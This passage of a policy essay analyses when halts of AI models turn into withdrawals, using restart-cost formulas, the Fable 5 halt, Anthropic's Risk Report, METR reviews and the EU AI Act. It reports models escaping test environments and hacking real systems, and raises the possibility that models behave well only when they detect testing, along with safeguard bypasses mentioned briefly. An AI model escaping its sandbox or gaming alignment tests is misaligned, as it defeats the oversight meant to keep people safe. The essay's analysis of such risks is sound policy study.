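Two of the four halts ended in a return, counting Anthropic's two models as one case. The four are not a random sample, since they involved famous companies and drew heavy press coverage. The Commerce Department normally keeps letters like the one to Anthropic private, so a halt of a less prominent system could have escaped notice. Even in a random sample, two returns out of four would be consistent with a true return rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent.

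The cases also differ widely. The Italian orders concerned privacy, the American one concerned hacking, and Cruise ran a fleet of cars that could injure people directly. Cruise had to maintain vehicles and keep trained crews, so its costs were more like a power plant's than those of a company storing a model on a server.

In both quick returns, the owner could satisfy the regulator with a short list of specific changes. OpenAI wrote notices and added an age check. Anthropic blocked one reported technique for getting past its safeguards. Neither company had to prove that its system was safe in general, and Anthropic could not have proved that no other such techniques existed. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that probably no developer could achieve perfect resistance to them, and that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

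No regulator has yet required the developer of a halted AI model to rule out unknown faults. Fable 5's return after nineteen days is therefore evidence of how fast a developer can fix a known fault, but very little evidence of how long a model would stay halted under that requirement.

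## Would demanding restart standards turn AI halts into withdrawals?

Fable 5 came back after nineteen days, and the technical part of its return was fixing one known bypass. A future order might require evidence that a model is safe in general, which would take much longer to produce and may be impossible. Whether that requirement would amount to a withdrawal depends mostly on how much of the model's short life the search for evidence would take.

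### A crossover point for an AI model

Suppose a government halts a leading AI model just after its launch. All the figures in this example are invented. The developer can keep selling its older models, so v is only what the halted model would earn beyond the next best one, $100 million a month. The model has nine months left before a successor replaces it. The chance of permission is 0.8, the fix and the proof together cost $50 million, and keeping the model ready costs $5 million a month. The crossover point is

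d* = (0.8 × 100 × 9 − 50) / (0.8 × 100 + 5) = 670 / 85, or about 7.9 months

The table sets the model beside the hypothetical reactor from the first section and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Crossover, AI model | Crossover, reactor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 months | 24 months |
| Repair and proof cost twice as much | 7.3 months | 17 months |
| Holding cost doubles | 7.4 months | 14 months |
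| Chance of permission halves | 6.9 months | 10 months |
| Remaining life halves | 3.6 months | 8 months |

The developer can bear a delay of 88 percent of the model's remaining life, compared with 22 percent for the reactor's owner, so costs alone would rarely make a developer give up. The crossover point can never be later than the end of the product's life, and it comes shortly before the end if the product is cheap to fix and store. A strict standard would retire such a model mainly by using up its remaining life. The developer could release a successor and stop working on the old model's return without announcing a retirement.

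Each month of delay still costs the developer $85 million in expected earnings and holding costs, more than the fix and the proof cost together.

The example also assumes steady earnings, but a new model probably produces most of its gain early, before rivals catch up. If the gain starts at $200 million a month and falls steadily to zero over the nine months, the total is the same but the crossover point drops to about six months. A three-month halt would then eliminate 56 percent of the model's value instead of a third.

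### How long a model is worth restoring

The model's remaining life may be shorter than nine months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.2, about five months later, in November. The nineteen-day halt took up about 12 percent of that interval. San Onofre's halt had lasted sixteen months when Edison gave up, about three times as long as the interval. If the invented developer's model had five months of remaining life instead of nine, the crossover point would fall to about four months.

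Anthropic was developing models even faster than its release dates suggest. By 15 July, five weeks after it launched Fable 5, it had an unreleased model that it rated slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

Competition also shortens a model's commercial life. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer whose best model is off the market for half a year could therefore lose its lead without releasing or cancelling anything. Cruise was in this position when its cars were halted and its rival Waymo kept operating.

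One interval between two models is weak evidence for a typical lifetime, and a model keeps some value after a better one appears. Customers who have built products around a model may prefer to keep it, and Anthropic used an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. But v measures the gain over the next best model, and most of that gain probably disappears when a successor arrives.

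### Proof that may not exist

A developer can show that it has blocked a particular bypass by trying it again. Showing that a model has no hidden tendency to act against its developer's intentions, which researchers call misalignment, is a different kind of task, and it became more pressing in 2026. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that over the summer, models from several leading companies escaped their test environments, in some cases hacking into real systems while pursuing a goal.

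Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what an attempt at such proof looks like. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour without Anthropic noticing is "very unlikely". The argument combines experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how Anthropic trained the models being assessed, and tests of those models. Anthropic judges that each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

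Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic lists a possible shared weakness among the report's limitations, which is that models may recognise they are being tested more often than it believes. If models behave well only when they detect a test, that could undermine the evidence from both earlier and current models.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review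 was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report, so a deeper investigation might have left them either more or less reassured.

If limited ability is the main reason to think a model is safe, the case for safety weakens as new models become more capable. A regulator that halts a more capable model would need another reason to allow it back into use, and neither Anthropic nor METR has yet supplied one.

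People can disagree about numerical thresholds too, even though these might seem easier to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up AI research dangerously. METR had access to extensive private data this time and again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

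More testing would help less than it does with drugs. Idenix had 67 patients, too few to rule out even a fairly common harm, whereas an AI developer can run millions of test conversations. By the same rule of thumb, about three million trials without a failure would suggest a true failure rate below one in a million. But that holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment tests. She finds no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

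Making a restart condition stricter can therefore turn it from difficult to impossible to meet with known methods. Blocking one technique took Anthropic less than three weeks. Requiring independent testers to search for a month without finding a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, would be harder to satisfy but would have a defined endpoint. Nobody knows how to rule out misalignment, so if that were the condition, p would be close to zero however much the developer spent.

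### What is lost if the model never returns

A developer can store a model's weights cheaply, so giving up on a restart does not destroy the model the way dismantling destroys a reactor. If someone discovers a better method of proof two years later, the developer can still apply it to the stored model. By then, however, the model will probably have little commercial value and be useful mainly for research or to customers who want that particular version.

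The successor matters more, because users of a halted model lose only its advantage over the next best one, and they get that advantage back when a sound replacement arrives. JCAR015's successor won approval for a different disease, but an AI successor is usually a closer substitute, since it can write the same code and answer the same questions. If a halt covers one model and the next arrives in five months, "withdrawal" accurately describes what happened to the model but overstates the effect on its users.

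For some models, withdrawal would also be the right result. It was right that magrolimab stayed off the market, and a developer that cannot show a dangerous model to be safe has no obvious claim to sell it. But a standard no model can meet keeps sound models out of use along with dangerous ones. If five of 100 models are dangerous, it blocks 95 sound models to stop those five. This is worthwhile if a dangerous model does more than 19 times as much harm as a sound one does good. That is clearly not the case when the problem is a poor privacy notice, but it could well be when a model might help attackers shut down power grids or people might lose control of it.

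Strict standards might also fail in the opposite way, by letting dangerous models through. Alek Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examines proposals to make developers argue convincingly that a model is safe before deploying it. In his essay *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, he maintains that nobody knows how to make such an argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, even in theory. He expects auditors to approve dangerous models anyway, because commercial pressure will be strong and the evidence will be confusing and disputed.

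Fable 5's return partly fits his prediction. The government did not insist on proof that the safeguards had no other weaknesses. That may have been sensible, because the known weakness seems to have been minor. But the decision suggests that officials may lower an impossible standard rather than keep a popular product off the market.

### What the halt covers

A halt order can cover one model, that model and the developer's later ones, or all training above some level of ability. The developer can avoid the halt by moving to a successor only if the order does not cover that successor.

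When an order halts only one model, the developer has a reason to give up early on a restart, because the same engineers could be finishing the next model. Suppose reassigning them would bring the successor forward enough to be worth $200 million. In the version of the formula that includes an alternative project, the crossover point then drops from 7.9 months to about 5.5 months. The developer loses little by abandoning the halted model.

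If the order also covers successors, the developer can't escape it by renaming its product or releasing a new version, so the whole product line is at stake. With 60 months of useful life instead of nine and the other inputs unchanged, the crossover point is about 56 months. A broad halt is therefore less likely than a narrow one to end in voluntary retirement. The developer has strong reason to keep applying, hire lawyers and lobby for easier conditions. If the proof doesn't exist, the halt stays in place indefinitely while the developer keeps trying to have it lifted.

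A halt order should cover every model that may share the fault. If a filter has a hole, that means every model that relies on the filter, but not models with a different one. If the fault comes from the training process, other models trained in the same way are suspect even if no one has seen them misbehave. The FDA reasoned this way when it stopped both of Idenix's guanosine drugs because another company's guanosine drug had caused harm. If it had stopped only IDX184, Idenix could have continued with the other drug, which might have carried the same danger.

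A developer can use an unreleased model to write code or train the next one. An order that stopped only sales would let that work continue, so it might not even slow development of the successor.

A halt on all AI development also raises the question of whether the industry could restart. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment drives most of AI's recent progress and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers an extremely long stop unlikely because people will not forget about such a valuable technology.

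They may be describing different lengths of time. Geron's and TeGenero's research returned under new owners after years without progress, which supports Grace's view that useful knowledge survives. But each revival needed new money, and an industry that has borrowed to build data centres must pay much more to wait out a halt than a company that only has to store a file of weights. A general pause of a year could bankrupt some developers without ending the technology.

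### Restart conditions in existing texts

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching the market, and recall as taking back or disabling a system that customers already have. Article 93 does not set out how a withdrawn model can return to the market.

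The EU AI Act does offer a way to avoid withdrawal. Officials can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model poses a systemic risk and the provider offers commitments to reduce it, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. This resembles the NRC's confirmatory action letters, except that the commitments in those letters are formally voluntary.

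In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. It is probably better read as a ban with a possible exception than as a halt, because nobody has yet built superintelligence, so no existing product would lose operating life while scientists debated its safety.

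Anthropic's measures of November 2026 were voluntary, so they fall outside the definition of a regulatory halt, but they include something close to restart conditions. According to CyberScoop, the company paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which it had found to be below the standard that more capable models required. It separately delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

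Both conditions specify the work to do, but neither sets a target that outsiders can measure. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met them, so it runs little risk of being unable to restart. A company that sets its own halt can also choose a convenient time for it. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway.

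The pause took staff away from the teams that build Anthropic's models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees off those teams, in addition to dozens it had already moved to alignment and security work. Its shares nevertheless rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not treat a short pause that would probably end as the loss of a product.

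Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" given how close his rivals were. The AI Futures Project calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that figure is slightly too low. Amodei's assessment is compatible with a postponement of only days, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead over its competitors and still barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

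Amodei has proposed going further in legislation. In June he wrote that governments should have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model fails high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a framework that would extend this power to training and internal use. He wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor.

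Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A fixed period can't turn into a withdrawal by accident, because it ends whether or not the developer has proved the model safe. For the same reason, reaching the end of the period gives no assurance that the model is safe.

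| Text | What it would stop | What would end the stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Availability of a model in the EU | Not stated, though binding commitments can prevent it | European Commission |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public support | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of its new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers | Anthropic |
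| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | Enough progress on safety and security | Anthropic |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a stronger model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | The calendar, then the agency |

Only the waiting period has an end that an outsider could identify in advance. Under the others, a developer or the public would learn only later how much evidence is enough.

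### Effects before any halt

The expected length of a halt also influences what regulators and developers do beforehand. A regulator that suspects a fault must weigh the harm of leaving a faulty product in use against the waste of stopping a sound one. If H is the harm from a real fault, C the cost of halting a sound product and q the chance that the fault is real, a halt is worthwhile when q·H is greater than (1 − q)·C, or

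q > C / (C + H)

Suppose a fault in the invented model would do $1 billion of harm. If a halt lasts one month, stopping a sound model wastes $100 million, and officials should halt the model once the chance of a fault passes 9 percent. If halts in practice always last for the rest of the model's life, the waste is $900 million and the threshold rises to 47 percent. Officials who put the chance of a fault at 30 percent would therefore halt the model only if they expected the halt to last a month. For a fault that could do $100 billion of harm, both thresholds are below 1 percent, so the expected length of the halt should matter much less.

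The NRC faced a choice of this kind at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 it asked operators of the reactors most likely to have cracks around the tubes in their vessel lids to inspect the tubes by 31 December. A tube that broke loose could let cooling water escape from the reactor. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. According to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, the company warned that stopping early could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio.

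NRC staff had prepared an emergency shutdown order, but senior officials held it back, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to a report by the agency's inspector general described in Sullivan's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Help With the Fine Print*. The NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002, about seven weeks past the deadline. In March, inspectors found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the six-inch steel lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

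The inspector general concluded, in a passage that the NRC (2003) included in its reply, that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's losses largely explained the delay. On behalf of all the commissioners, the agency's chairman, Meserve (2003), called the report largely "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and described the delay as slight. He had a point about its length, since acid almost certainly needed far longer than seven weeks to do that damage. But the agreement kept a badly weakened vessel in service for those weeks, even though the NRC already had reason to look inside.

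The NRC was considering an early inspection that it expected to be short, so fear of a permanent closure cannot explain the decision. This makes the case more worrying for AI, because if several weeks of lost revenue can influence a regulator, the likely loss of an entire product should influence it more. The shutdown that followed lasted over two years, according to a later CBS News report, so the owner's estimate of the cost of an early stop was also a poor guide to what was at stake.

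GAO found another cause, the NRC's lack of guidance on when to shut down a plant, which a regulator could correct more easily. The NRC used the guidance for licence changes instead and did not always follow it. Agencies that may have to halt AI models could write their criteria before an emergency, when no particular company's revenue is at stake.

Developers may hide a fault if reporting it would end the model. Suppose that reporting a fault leads to a one-month halt and a $50 million fix, for a total cost of $150 million. Suppose also that hiding it carries a 30 percent chance of discovery, and that a developer caught hiding it loses the whole $900 million the model could have earned. The expected cost of hiding it is $270 million, so the developer should report. But if reporting also ends the model, reporting costs $900 million and hiding the fault is cheaper. The government would then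 need to fine developers caught hiding a fault more than $2.1 billion, on top of their lost earnings, to make reporting cheaper.

Companies sometimes conceal damaging facts about an accident. Monju's operator hid video of its sodium leak, and Cruise admitted filing a false report about its crash. Regulators therefore cannot assume full disclosure, though neither case shows that fear of a permanent halt was the reason for the concealment.

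The same fear can encourage prevention. Suppose a developer can halve a 10 percent chance of a serious fault before launch. That improvement is worth $7.5 million if a fault would cost the developer $150 million, and $45 million if a fault would mean losing the model. The harsher consequence gives the developer a reason to spend up to six times as much on preventing the fault.

Which effect is stronger depends on who is likely to discover the fault. Outsiders can find ways around a released model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did, so hiding a known bypass is risky and prevention looks better. Only the developer may see misbehaviour inside a training run, which makes concealment more tempting. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR and other evaluators "employee-like access". If such access raised the chance of discovery in the example from 30 to 90 percent, the fine needed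 would fall from $2.1 billion to $100 million. That assumes evaluators can tell the regulator what they find. METR had to let Anthropic redact non-public information from its November review, though it could say whether Anthropic had done so.

### Conditions, deadlines and costs

The simplest remedy is to state the restart conditions in the halt order. Just Security asked the Commerce Department to publish them, but only after Anthropic's models had gone offline. Knowing the conditions earlier would have helped Anthropic decide what to work on and let other developers check their own models for the same fault.

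A clear condition needs a way to measure the fault, and for bypasses there was none. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four things:

- how much ability it gives the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

An order could then require the developer to reduce a bypass's score below a stated level. The Amazon bypass would probably have scored low on the first measure, because every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the bypass's one demonstration of an attack. But companies that would face the orders are writing the scale, and Anthropic's example is its own product. A regulator that adopted the scale would need independent testers to score bypasses.

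Stating conditions helps much less if the regulator does not know what evidence would be enough. An order to "prove the model is aligned" is clear but impossible to satisfy. The regulator could instead allow a limited return, with selected customers, close monitoring and a date for the next review, which is roughly how Mythos 5 came back. A partial return produces evidence from real use and preserves some of the model's value, but as with JCAR015, the evidence may come from people who suffer harm.

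Deadlines for the regulator's reply would make more difference to AI than to reactors. The FDA's 30-day limit is less than 1 percent of the hypothetical reactor's remaining life but 11 percent of the AI model's. Suppose a developer needs three rounds of review and takes a month to prepare each answer. With 30-day reviews, the halt lasts about six months, and seeking a restart is worth $160 million at the outset. Ten-day reviews would shorten the halt to four months and raise that value to $330 million.

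A deadline also needs a consequence for missing it. Automatic permission to restart would put a dangerous model back in use if the office lacked the staff to decide in time, and it would tempt officials to reject every application just before the deadline. Without any consequence, the developer could only complain that the date had passed. A more workable rule might require a senior official to renew the halt publicly, with reasons and a new date. This would be milder than the automatic lapse that the Atlantic Council proposed.

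Shifting costs to the public would have little effect on AI halts if it covered only the developer's expenses. If the public paid the holding cost, the invented reactor's crossover point would move from 24 months to 83, but the model's would move only from 7.9 to 8.4, because its main cost is lost earnings. A government that replaced those earnings would be paying $100 million a month, and the developer would have little reason to hurry, much as guaranteed recovery at Yankee Rowe weakened the owner's reason to seek a restart. Officials might also hesitate to order halts. These problems would be smaller if the government owed compensation only when a later review found that the order had lacked reasonable grounds, and never when the developer had hidden the fault.

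Charging developers for a faster review looks more promising. A week's delay costs the developer about $20 million at the invented model's rate of loss. A $10 million fee that paid for enough testers to finish one week sooner would leave the developer better off and cost the public nothing. The fee would have to be the same whatever the review's outcome, and the regulator would have to choose the testers.
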